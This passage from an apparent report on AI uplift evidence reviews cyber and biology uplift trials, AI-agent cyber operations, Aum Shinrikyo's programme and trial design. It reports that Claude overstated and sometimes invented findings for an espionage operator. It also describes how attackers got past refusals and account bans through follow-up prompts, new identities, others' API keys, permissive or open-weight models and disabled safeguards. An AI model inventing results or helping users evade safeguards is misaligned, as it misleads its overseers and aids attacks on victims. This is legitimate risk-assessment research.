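Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, recruited 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in attacking systems to test their security, and half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Everyone had search engines but no language model for an hour-long simulated attack. They then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, with Llama 3 405B available in a chat window. The paper mentions no cap on queries. The researchers recorded how many phases of each challenge each person completed and how long they took.

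Novices completed 22% more phases in the hour with the model than in the hour without it, and took about 9 minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model and saved less than 2 minutes on each. Neither group's results differed significantly between the two hours, and no novice completed every phase of either challenge. The 22% appears to be relative, so if novices averaged one phase without the model, it amounts to roughly one extra phase for every five people.

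The model's speed may have mattered in such a short session. One example answer in the paper took 37 seconds to generate, so ten like it would take more than six minutes. Wan and colleagues suspect that some participants waited for complete answers to leave a full record for the observers, which an attacker would have no reason to do.

### Separating the model from practice

Everyone worked for an hour without the model before using it, so participants had an hour's practice by the time they got the model. Wan and colleagues list practice among the possible explanations for their results, along with time pressure when a session ran into someone's next meeting. Practice would make the model look more helpful than it was, while time pressure would have the opposite effect. Novices may also learn more from an hour's practice than experts, which could account for part of the gap between them.

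Meta's participants spent the extra hour on a new target and could carry over only what they had learned, whereas Amazon's second-day group went back to its own plans. Meta's study therefore can't show what a second hour on the first challenge would have achieved.

A crossover trial would separate the effect of practice from the model's effect. Researchers would randomly assign half the participants to use the model in the first hour and the rest to use it in the second, with each challenge used equally often in each hour. Suppose the model adds *m* phases and an hour's practice adds *p*. People who get the model second improve by *p* + *m* between the two hours, and people who get it first change by *p* − *m*. Half the difference between the two changes is *m*, and half their sum is *p*. If the changes were 0.5 and −0.1 phases, the model would add 0.3 phases and practice 0.2. Researchers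 using Meta's fixed order would have attributed all 0.5 to the model.

This calculation assumes that people learn as much from an hour with the model as from an hour without it. They might learn less with the model if they copy commands they don't understand. Researchers could test the assumption by adding two groups, one with the model in both hours and one with it in neither. To measure the effect of time, they would also keep some people on the first challenge for the second hour with the same tools. Meta had only 31 novices, so even the four basic groups would have had seven or eight each.

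### Eight hours with 2025 chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned a larger trial from RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which divided 157 people equally between a model group and a control group without AI. Participants ranged from novices to people with more technical skill, some of whom had a background in security. They had eight hours to work on challenges that formed three attack chains (sequences of steps that make up a complete attack). The models included o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

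Uplift in completing the chains was generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, and the margin of error on the 18 points could be as large as 22 points. The difference between the two groups' gains is even less certain, so it is only weak evidence that novices gain more.

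Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. With an eight-hour limit, working faster can also raise the completion rate. Someone who needed 16 hours without AI would run out of time, but would finish in just over seven hours with a model that made them 2.2 times as fast. But the speed figures cover only people who finished, so they provide little information about the harder chains.

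The novices' uplift was strongest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. A determined attacker could probably learn the same basics in a few weeks without a model, so this part of the uplift might shrink over a longer period. But easier first steps might lead more people to attempt attacks, and a trial that recruits and schedules its participants cannot measure that.

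Participants with AI also spent some of the eight hours dealing with safeguards. Half of them encountered refusals, and 40% of those (about one in five of all participants with AI) needed at least three follow-up messages.

### The same challenges with an agent

RAND then gave its challenges to newer models without recruiting new participants. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands and respond to the results itself. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and intervened only when a process stopped responding.

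Participants in the first trial rarely solved the harder challenges in eight hours with a 2025 chatbot, so a few extra hours would probably have helped far less than the change of system did. The retest changed both the model version and the tools, so it can't show how much each contributed. Claude Code carried out steps itself that chatbot users had to do by hand in the first trial, when they had to understand a suggestion, type it in and report what happened, and could make a mistake at each step.

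Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, but the retest was not an uplift trial, and they did not watch novices try. Some of the recorded times may also be shorter than they would have been from a fresh start, because one model saved time and money by using progress that another model had left on a target. Even so, the findings describe AI as of April 2026, so the original trial's chatbot results were already out of date for the harder challenges when RAND published them at the end of May.

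### One novice over almost a year

The longest study of a novice followed one computer science student. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes how the student learned to solve capture-the-flag challenges over almost a year with Cybersecurity AI, an open-source agent program running mostly on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student had about six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems, but no hacking experience and only one university course in security. After some practice challenges, the student attempted five from an Austrian national competition. The researchers compared the results with a survey of 29 people who had tried challenges from the same competition.

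| Challenge level | Surveyed people who solved it | Their average time | Student's time | Student's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 16 of 18 | 1.8 hours | 7 hours | Solved |
| Easy (web) | 7 of 7 | 0.8 hours | 1 hour | Solved |
| Easy (miscellaneous) | 10 of 10 | 2.3 hours | 1 hour | Solved |
| Medium | 1 of 4 | 3.3 hours | 10 hours | Not solved |
| Hard | 2 of 4 | 7.7 hours | 4 hours | Solved |

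The student's times for the five challenges add up to 23 hours, or about three working days, so almost a year of access does not mean a year of heavy use. The total is less than a sixth of the 156 hours in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

The student also made 59 attempts in those 23 hours, about one every 23 minutes. On every challenge, the student made more attempts than the surveyed people did on average. The agent let the student try new approaches quickly, but this did not always help. Twenty attempts over ten hours failed on the medium challenge. On the beginner challenge, the agent could not use one of its tools correctly, and the student had to do part of the work by hand.

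This closely followed case shows that someone with this background and these models could solve a hard competition challenge, and the logs record where the agent failed. The case also shows a change that a one-day trial would miss. Before the study, the student found these competitions intimidating and avoided them. Afterwards, the student felt able to do beginner-level tasks alone and was more willing to compete.

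One case can't show how much of the student's result came from the agent. The student's six years of technical work and year of practice might have been enough without it. The survey doesn't provide a reliable comparison, because its respondents chose to reply, recalled their own times and often used AI themselves; only 31% had never used it for this kind of work. The student was also one of the two researchers, and the other was already familiar with the agent program and its developers.

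The study also did not test whether the student's new skill lasted without the agent. Schachner and Wachter cite research in which people who used AI while learning a new software library acquired less skill. A stronger version of the study would have randomly assigned the student to attempt each challenge with or without the agent throughout the year. This would estimate uplift for one person and show whether it grew or shrank with practice, but not how other novices would fare.

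### Competitions with many teams

Competitions have more participants but weaker comparisons. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a three-day event with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams with agents did much better than similar teams without them, but less skilled teams had weaker results. The organiser, Hack The Box, suggests that beginners lacked the knowledge to check an agent's work and the skill to direct it. The best team without AI solved all 36 challenges, while the best team with AI solved 32.

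These results seem to conflict with RAND's hint that novices gain more. One possible reason is that directing an agent takes more skill than asking a chatbot questions, although RAND's retest suggests that newer agents need little direction. Another is that teams that used agents may have differed from the rest in skill, money or effort, since the published accounts do not describe random assignment. Hack The Box sells security training, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that teams need skill to use AI well.

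*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports on a 24-hour competition. Researchers logged every exchange between participants and an AI assistant, and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. This allows a comparison between people using AI and AI working alone, but estimating uplift would also require a group of people working without AI.

| Study | Participants | Time allowed | Models | Result |
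|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, 2024 | 62 employees | 1 hour without, then 1 hour with the model | Llama 3 405B | Novices completed 22% more phases, experts 6% fewer; not significant |
| Aguirre and colleagues, 2026 | 157, randomly assigned | 8 hours | Several chatbots from 2025 | Novices +18 points and technical participants +5 on the easiest chain; generally not significant |
| Schachner and Wachter, 2026 | 1 student | 23 logged hours within almost a year | Agent, mostly with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet | Solved 4 of 5 challenges; no control group |
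| Mitchell, 2026 | 1,078 teams | 3 days | AI agents | Larger gains for experienced teams; assignment not described as random |

### Human hours and the agent's budget

In a cyber exercise, a command usually works or fails within seconds, and the target is still there for another try. An agent can act on that feedback without a person and continue overnight, whereas a failed attempt in laboratory biology can waste days, and a person has to start the next one. The most important limit in a cyber trial may therefore be the agent's computing budget, usually counted in tokens, rather than the hours its user spends working.

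AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested the effect of larger token budgets. Agents solved about 8% of the institute's short cyber tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens broke into a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to breach. AISI also estimated that, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models had an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert about two hours. Raising the cap to 50 million extended this to tasks that take about 14 hours.

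AISI found that extra computing helped most where an agent can check its own work. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI expects smaller gains where feedback is slow and noisy, as it is in laboratory biology. An agent can improve a written protocol overnight, but someone has to grow the cells before it can learn whether they survived.

A December 2026 result shows how far an agent's working time can exceed a trial session. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra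 and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still compatible with a true success rate of about 74%.

The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Nobody needed to stay with the agent while it ran. If researchers had switched it off at the end of an eight-hour session like RAND's, a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run would have been about half finished. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would have stopped it after roughly half an hour, assuming it used tokens at a steady rate.

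The test had no human participants, so it did not measure uplift. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than intended. An attacker using a public service would face refusals and monitoring, and a 15-hour run would give the provider a long time to notice the attack. Help Net Security reports that a person steering the agent might improve the results.

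Making many attempts also helps an attacker less if the target responds to failures. If an agent has a 10% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one success, and 50 give it more than 99%. The simulated network had automated protection but no security staff. On a real network, each failure might alert staff, who could then shut the attacker out long before it used up its tokens.

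Future trials could measure the effects of session length and token budget by assigning both at random. Some participants would get two hours and others eight, and within each group some would have an agent with 2 million tokens and others one with 100 million. The agents would keep running after the participants left. If success depended mainly on the token budget, longer sessions would make little difference.

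## How long real attackers have taken

Case records only partly support the common criticism of short trials that a real attacker would have months and could question a model without limit. The best-documented terrorist attempt to make biological weapons lasted years, but attackers using AI agents have broken into company networks within hours. Some of these attackers used models very heavily, although providers blocked requests and closed accounts along the way.

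### Years of work by Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) studied the cult's chemical and biological weapons programmes with help from key insiders. Bleek worked on the early stages of that research and draws on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, which calls the biological programme the most extensive yet found outside a government.

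The cult was large and well funded. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, controlled some two dozen properties there, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. About a dozen people close to the leader carried out the crimes. Other members staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what the sites were for.

The cult began work on biological weapons in 1990 and released its first material within months. That autumn, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid, so it dismantled its weapons facilities. It started again in 1992 and carried out more releases in 1993. These dates span about four calendar years but allow at most about three years of active work. Bleek doesn't give the hours worked, so they can't be compared with the time allowed in a trial.

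None of the biological releases appears to have harmed anyone. Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task. He thinks the cult probably failed at an early step and would probably have failed at several later ones.

Aum kept trying after its failures and changed its approach between 1990 and 1992. But it also went ahead with releases in 1990 after its own tests had shown no effect. Another year would have done little for a group in that position unless somebody found the early mistake. A language model might have pointed out the mistake, but we can't tell from this case whether anyone would have asked it or listened to the answer.

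Expertise seems to have mattered more than time. The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had studied virology at doctoral level, so many trials would have counted him as an expert. But he lacked the practical experience with bacteria that the work required. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's view that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas people with the right training can make chemical weapons by following a recipe.

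Aum's chemical programme, which ran alongside the biological one, did kill people. That fits Danzig's explanation, but chemical weapons may be easier to make, so comparing the two programmes doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. The comparison does suggest that a doctorate is a rough guide to whether someone has the skill for a particular task.

Very few cases are comparable to this one. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, described Aum as the only group that had tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. Bleek adds one comparable non-state attempt, the 2001 letters that carried anthrax bacteria to American news media and Congress. The 89 biological plots behind Amazon's thresholds must therefore include many much smaller efforts.

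### Scientists who used Claude for weeks

Aum's programme predates language models, and no public record appears to describe anyone making a biological weapon with a model's help. The nearest evidence is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which includes five cases of research that could also serve a weapons programme. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they meant harm. The cases show how heavily skilled people use a model, but not how long an attack takes.

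One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning and analysing experiments on bird flu. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants in the model group averaged 23 prompts a day, or about 900 each over 39 sessions. Including the model's replies, that is about 1,800 messages each. The researcher exchanged more, but perhaps not many more.

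Anthropic's filters had limited this researcher to two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and the company judged that most of the help was clerical. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. Hours of use are therefore a poor measure of how much help someone got unless the model is also known.

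### Cyber operations lasting hours or weeks

Records of cyber attacks are more numerous and cover much shorter periods. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. The report gives no start date, so the campaign's full length is unknown.

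Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. In another, the model worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. If the shortest model time in each example goes with the shortest operator time, and the longest with the longest, the model worked 18 to 30 times as long as the operator.

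Those minutes don't include building the attack system or choosing the targets, and Anthropic doesn't say how long either took. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so people had to check its claims. Even so, measured the way trials measure time, an operator spent less than half an hour on each of the two stages for which Anthropic gives times.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes further operations, in which attackers used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) covers attacks that used other companies' models. It summarises an investigation by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. These attackers used Cairn, a free program that lets a model carry out an intrusion step by step.

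| Operation | People | Duration on record | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | State-sponsored group, size not given | Several days at least; start unknown | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| Political campaign by a hacktivist | 1 | A month | 42 targets, at least 14 breached |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Several, apparently working separately | About 3 hours for one takeover; about 3 weeks of use of one stolen key | Many organisations' data stolen |
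| Attacks on AI companies | Not stated | About 4 days | About 30 targets; attacker never got the unreleased Claude model it wanted |
| Cairn campaign | Probably 1 or a small team | 20 minutes to over 50 hours per operation | At least 19 targets; access or data at 10 |

RAND's eight-hour cyber trial was longer than the fastest of these breaches. But trial participants had to attack the system they were given, while real attackers could try dozens of targets and move on from the difficult ones. A three-hour takeover therefore shows how quickly a weak target can be breached and isn't a reliable estimate for an average one.

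Some of the work had also happened before the recorded time began. The ShinyHunters takeover started from a stolen access token, and one task in the Cairn campaign came with network addresses and shared passwords that somebody had already collected. After breaking in, GTG-1002 seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer operations, so the time to break in can be a small part of the total time.

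Most attackers had not handed this much of the work to a model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% were used to develop tools such as malware, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, were used to move through a network after breaking in. These results suggest that attackers more often use a model mainly for help with code than leave it running inside a victim's network. The study does not report how long the accounts stayed open.

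### Monitored accounts and privately run models

Most of these attackers used commercial models, whose providers can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Closing an account did not always stop them for long. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. The hacktivist avoided account closures by running the whole campaign on other people's API keys, the codes that give software paid access to a model.

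Blocking particular requests may have limited attackers more than closing accounts did. The platform's operator used a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse, and the bird flu researcher had to use weaker versions of Claude. Neither ran out of queries, but both were limited in which models would answer them.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without a provider. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that this makes it hard to see how people use the models, and that users can remove the safeguards. A privately run copy has no account that anyone could close, so its owner can use it for as long as the hardware lasts.

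The usual cost is a less capable model, though the size of the gap depends on the test. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives several results for the open-weight GLM-5.3:

- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems on cyber tasks.
- In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set.
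- In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.

On these figures, GLM-5.3 was close to the best closed models at attacking a single flaw but well behind at carrying out a multi-stage attack. The Cairn attackers used the older GLM 5.2 and two DeepSeek models, none of which refused. They appear to have switched to the stronger DeepSeek model when the weaker one failed against a target. Help Net Security does not say whether the attackers ran the models themselves or used a hosted service, whose provider might have been able to monitor them.

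Each kind of access resembles different trials. The trials that kept safeguards on, including those by Mouton and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Aguirre and colleagues, most closely resemble access through a monitored account. They include refusals but were not designed to reproduce bans or the effort of getting new accounts and hiding who uses them.

Trials with safeguards or filters off, such as Anthropic's and the one by Hong and colleagues, are closer to private use because the models were less likely to refuse. But those models were closed and among the strongest of their time, so the results may overstate how much an open-weight model of the same period would have helped. Meta's two trials used Llama 3, which anyone could download, but participants had it for six hours at most.

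### Missing and unfinished cases

If a provider shuts down an operation, the recorded duration is only a minimum, because nobody knows how long the attacker would have continued. Operations that nobody noticed are missing from the record. These may include the longest ones, since a patient attacker who makes few requests is probably harder to detect.

Failed attempts also go unrecorded. The authorities did not notice Aum's releases in 1990. Police collected samples near one of the 1993 releases after neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995. If the cult had stopped before then, its biological programme might never have become public. A group that gave up after six months would be even less likely to leave a record, so the known cases probably overrepresent persistent attackers.

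Much of the evidence on attacks that use AI comes from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic says it chose the cases in its 2026 report because they were notable and new, not typical. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. They found that the share of accounts posing at least a medium risk rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A provider also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own model, so its records can understate how long an attacker took and how much help they had.

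Outside investigators can fill some of these gaps. Unit 42 studied the Cairn campaign independently of the models' developers. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analysed prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos had collected from the machines of attackers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Such logs can show one person moving between several companies' models, which no single provider can see.

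### Ranges for each kind of attacker

The records support only rough ranges, and most of the upper ends are uncertain:

- **A funded group trying to make a biological weapon:** about four calendar years for Aum, with a break of more than a year, and no success.
- **A trained scientist using a model for risky research:** from an hour for one document to several weeks of planning. None of these people is known to have been an attacker.
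- **One person or a small team breaking into networks with AI:** from 20 minutes to a little over two days for a single operation, and from four days to a month for a campaign.
- **A larger espionage group using AI:** at least several days for GTG-1002. Another group described by Anthropic kept an automated search for software flaws going for at least a month.
- **A novice making a biological weapon with a model:** no known case, so no range.

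It is reasonable to assume that a biological weapon would take attackers months or years, though this assumption is based mainly on one group that failed. None of the AI-assisted cyber operations with a stated length lasted much longer than a month.

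## Extending a result to more time, more use and newer models

The longest laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, while Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme lasted about four years. To apply the trial's result to a longer attempt, a reader has to assume how participants would have continued after the last session. Assumptions that fit the eight weeks of data equally well lead to very different results after a year.

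### Three possible success curves

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of the control group completed the core sequence of tasks in eight weeks. The simplest way to extend that figure is to assume a constant weekly rate of success among people who have not yet finished. With a rate *r*, the share who have succeeded after *t* weeks is:

*p* = 1 − exp(−*r* × *t*)

If 6.6% of people finish within eight weeks, the weekly rate is about 0.0085, so a little under 1% of the remaining people finish each week. The formula then gives 36% finishing within 52 weeks.

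A model could change this curve in several ways. The three below are illustrations, not estimates. In the real trial, slightly fewer people finished with the models than without them.

- **Faster progress:** the model doubles the weekly rate of success.
- **More people able to finish:** only 20% of people could ever complete the tasks with the internet alone, and the model raises this to 40%. Those who can finish do so at the same pace in both groups.
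- **Delayed help:** the model doubles the weekly rate, but only after people have spent eight weeks learning to use it.

| Illustration | 8 weeks (control, model) | 26 weeks | 52 weeks | Risk ratio at 8 and 52 weeks | Difference at 8 and 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progress | 6.6%, 12.8% | 20%, 36% | 36%, 59% | 1.9, then 1.6 | 6 points, then 23 |
| More people able to finish | 6.6%, 13.2% | 15%, 29% | 19%, 37% | 2.0 throughout | 7 points, then 19 |
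| Delayed help | 6.6%, 6.6% | 20%, 31% | 36%, 56% | 1.0, then 1.6 | 0 points, then 20 |

Researchers could barely tell from an eight-week trial whether the model speeds people up or enables more of them to finish. The model group's success rate would differ by 0.4 percentage points between the two cases, which is about a third of one person in a group of 77. The dates of the successes would hardly help, because about 52% of the model group's successes would fall in the first four weeks if the model speeds people up, and about 55% if it enables more of them to finish.

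If the model only speeds people up, the control group gradually catches up, so after a year the ratio is lower even though the gap in percentage points has almost quadrupled. If the model enables more people to finish, the ratio is still 2 after a year, but far fewer people succeed in either group than in the first case.

With delayed help, an eight-week trial would find nothing, however many people took part, because the effect would not yet exist.

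A longer trial would also need fewer participants. An eight-week trial would need about 360 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the faster progress. A year-long trial would need about 70 per group, slightly fewer than Hong and colleagues had. But researchers would have to run a laboratory for a year, and the models would be a year old by the end.

### Why a constant rate can mislead

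Only five people in the control group finished, so chance alone makes the starting figure of 6.6% uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.8% to 14.5%. If people kept finishing at a constant rate, those bounds would rise to 17% and 64% after a year.

The projection is also uncertain because the completion rate may not have been constant. The tasks opened in stages, so nobody could have finished in the first days. If participants could finish only after week four, the same 6.6% would imply twice the weekly rate from then on, and 56% of the control group would finish within a year instead of 36%.

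The formula becomes implausible over several years. With faster progress, it predicts that 83% of the control group and 97% of the model group would finish within four years. Aum had about four years, money and trained staff, but failed at a harder version of the task. The formula assumes a constant rate, so it doesn't account for people who give up or never find their mistake. The illustration in which only some people can ever finish allows for both, but no trial has measured that share.

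"A year" also needs a definition. A week in the trial meant about 20 working hours, so 52 such weeks come to roughly 1,000 hours. A full-time attacker would reach that total in about six months, although cells would take just as long to grow.

### Data that would separate the curves

The most direct method is to keep some participants in the trial for longer and see whether successes become less frequent. By week 26, about 0.7% of the control group would still be finishing each week if the rate stayed constant, compared with 0.3% if only a fifth of the group could ever finish.

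Researchers could test whether practice increases the help people get from a model by randomly choosing some participants to use it for eight weeks on unrelated work before the laboratory tasks begin. If those participants gained more from the model than beginners did from the start of the tasks, a short trial of beginners would understate how much the model helps experienced users.

Intermediate steps can provide more data without a longer trial. Only nine people completed the core sequence, but many more completed its early steps. Researchers could estimate how quickly people move from each step to the next and combine those estimates into a projected curve of completions over time. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible, but people who reach a late step slowly may be weaker participants who would take longer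 over the remaining steps. The half-hourly answers in the computer-based biology trial provide similar detail, but only over a period of hours.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* suggests that novices' performance over 156 hours could give some idea of how they would handle more complex tasks over longer periods. To test this, researchers would need at least one group that did both the 156-hour tasks and the longer, more complex ones.

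### More queries to the same model

An attacker who can question a model without limit will sometimes get a correct answer that a trial participant missed. If a model answers a hard question correctly 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who asks ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one correct answer. But if they can't tell which answer is right and pick one at random, their chance of acting on a correct answer is still 30%. If the model makes the same mistake every time, asking again doesn't help even an expert who would recognise the right answer.

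Extra queries therefore help if people can recognise better answers or ask better questions. A failed experiment can also reveal that an answer was wrong, though this is slow in laboratory biology. Better questions can give the model new information, as when a novice uploads a photograph of unhealthy cells instead of rewording a written question 20 times.

People don't necessarily learn to use models well on their own. In interviews for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, researchers who had run uplift trials said that participants given a model often use it less than expected. Some had also seen participants rely on the model so much that they neglected the rest of the internet. The interviewees thought access to several models might improve results because participants can use one model to check another's output.

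Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher at an AI company who expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but possibly much more for the same person after six months of learning. In the laboratory trial, participants' earlier experience with language models did not significantly change the models' effect on the task of growing cells (p = 0.12). However, the sample was small and experience was not randomly assigned, so this evidence is too limited to test the researcher's expectation.

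### A trial of the cap itself

If researchers randomly assigned caps on prompts, they would have to set them low enough to restrict participants' use. Participants in the laboratory trial averaged 23 prompts a day, so one group might get ten per session, another 25, and a third an unlimited number. Researchers would learn little from a cap of 200, because almost nobody would reach it.

Researchers would compare everyone assigned to each cap, including people who used fewer prompts than allowed. If they compared only the people who reached the cap, the result would depend on who chose to use the model heavily, as in the laboratory trial. A cap might also make people think harder before each question, so the result would include the effect of having a limit as well as the effect of getting fewer answers.

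The design would be more informative if half of each group, chosen at random, received extensive practice in questioning the model and checking its replies. If a higher query cap helped only the trained participants, the benefit of extra queries would depend on skill. If it helped trained and untrained participants equally, a trial with a low cap would understate uplift even for beginners.

A trial that measures the effect of a cap would have to be large. In the laboratory trial, 69% of the model group grew cells, compared with 55% of the control group. If a cap removed half of that advantage, so that 62% of the capped group succeeded, researchers would need more than 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Shorter computer tasks would need fewer participants because each person could attempt many of them under different caps. But participants might apply what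 they learned on an uncapped task to a capped one, which would make the cap look less important.

### How often to repeat a trial

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, published lessons from it through METR in February 2026. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and participants received two of them. He notes that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too short for a trial of this kind.

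The trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million to develop and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so he thinks money is less of an obstacle than people assume. Researchers can run a benchmark on every later model at little extra cost, but he argues that models now beat most new benchmarks within months, after which researchers have to pay for another. He sees a shortage of skilled staff as the greater problem. Four people devoted over a year to the trial.

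He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps twice a year at first and more often later, with benchmarks run on each model released in between. Each trial would cover several models, because most of the cost is fixed and adding a model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants.

Even with two trials a year, the evidence would lag behind the newest models. Hong and colleagues began their sessions in June 2025 and published in February 2026, about eight months later. If every trial took that long and new results were published every six months, the latest results would always be for models that participants had started using between eight and 14 months earlier.

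Righetti also suggests continuous recruitment for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. New participants would join as new models came out. Researchers would compare people in the two groups who started at the same time, so both groups would have the same search engines and a similar general familiarity with AI. But recruiting 153 people over a year means about 13 a month, or six or seven per group. Researchers could see a trend only by combining many months of data and assuming that uplift changes smoothly.

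### Separating better models from better users

Repeating a trial does not by itself show why the result changed. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that if the same people returned six months later, they would be more familiar with language models and would perform differently. Another wanted trials to separate how well people use AI now from how well they would use the same model after several more years of practice.

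A second trial could separate the effect of better users from that of a better model by giving some new participants the old model and others the latest one. Suppose the old model raised success by 5 points in the first trial, and in the second the old model raises it by 8 and the new one by 12. The extra 3 points for the old model probably come from better users, and the remaining 4 from the better model.

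This works only if the old model is still available and unchanged. One interviewee found that a publicly offered model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier snapshot was gone. If an update reaches everyone in the model group at once, the comparison with the control group stays fair, but the result applies to a changing system. If it reaches only some of them, it can bias the comparison.

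*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the RAND working paper on the same interviews, presents versioned systems as one emerging solution. Developers would guarantee a fixed model for the length of a study, explicitly label each version and configuration, and provide secure access to old snapshots. Outside researchers need the developer's cooperation for all of this.

### Benchmarks between trials

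Benchmarks are quick enough to run on every release, so researchers could in principle use them to extend a trial's result to newer models. They would run trials with models of differing ability, measure how uplift changes with benchmark scores, and use that relationship to estimate a new model's uplift from its score.

The evidence for such a relationship is still very weak. According to METR, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. When novices had o3 and other models in the laboratory, the estimated risk ratio for the core tasks was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That is one uncertain result for a mixture of models, and researchers would need several results to estimate the relationship.

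A second trial might not be enough. Suppose a later group of models scored 20 points higher on a benchmark and the estimated ratio rose to 1.8. If the interval were about as wide as before, the results would be compatible with a steep increase, no increase or even a fall.

New tools can also change how much a model helps people without changing its answers to benchmark questions. An agent program or a better interface, for example, may make the model much easier to use. RAND's retest of its cyber challenges showed how much results can change when both the model and its tools change.

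Low benchmark scores used to help rule out danger, but many models now score too highly for that. Researchers could still treat a sudden jump in scores as a reason to run the next trial sooner, without claiming to know how large the uplift will be.

### What forecasters expected from the laboratory trial

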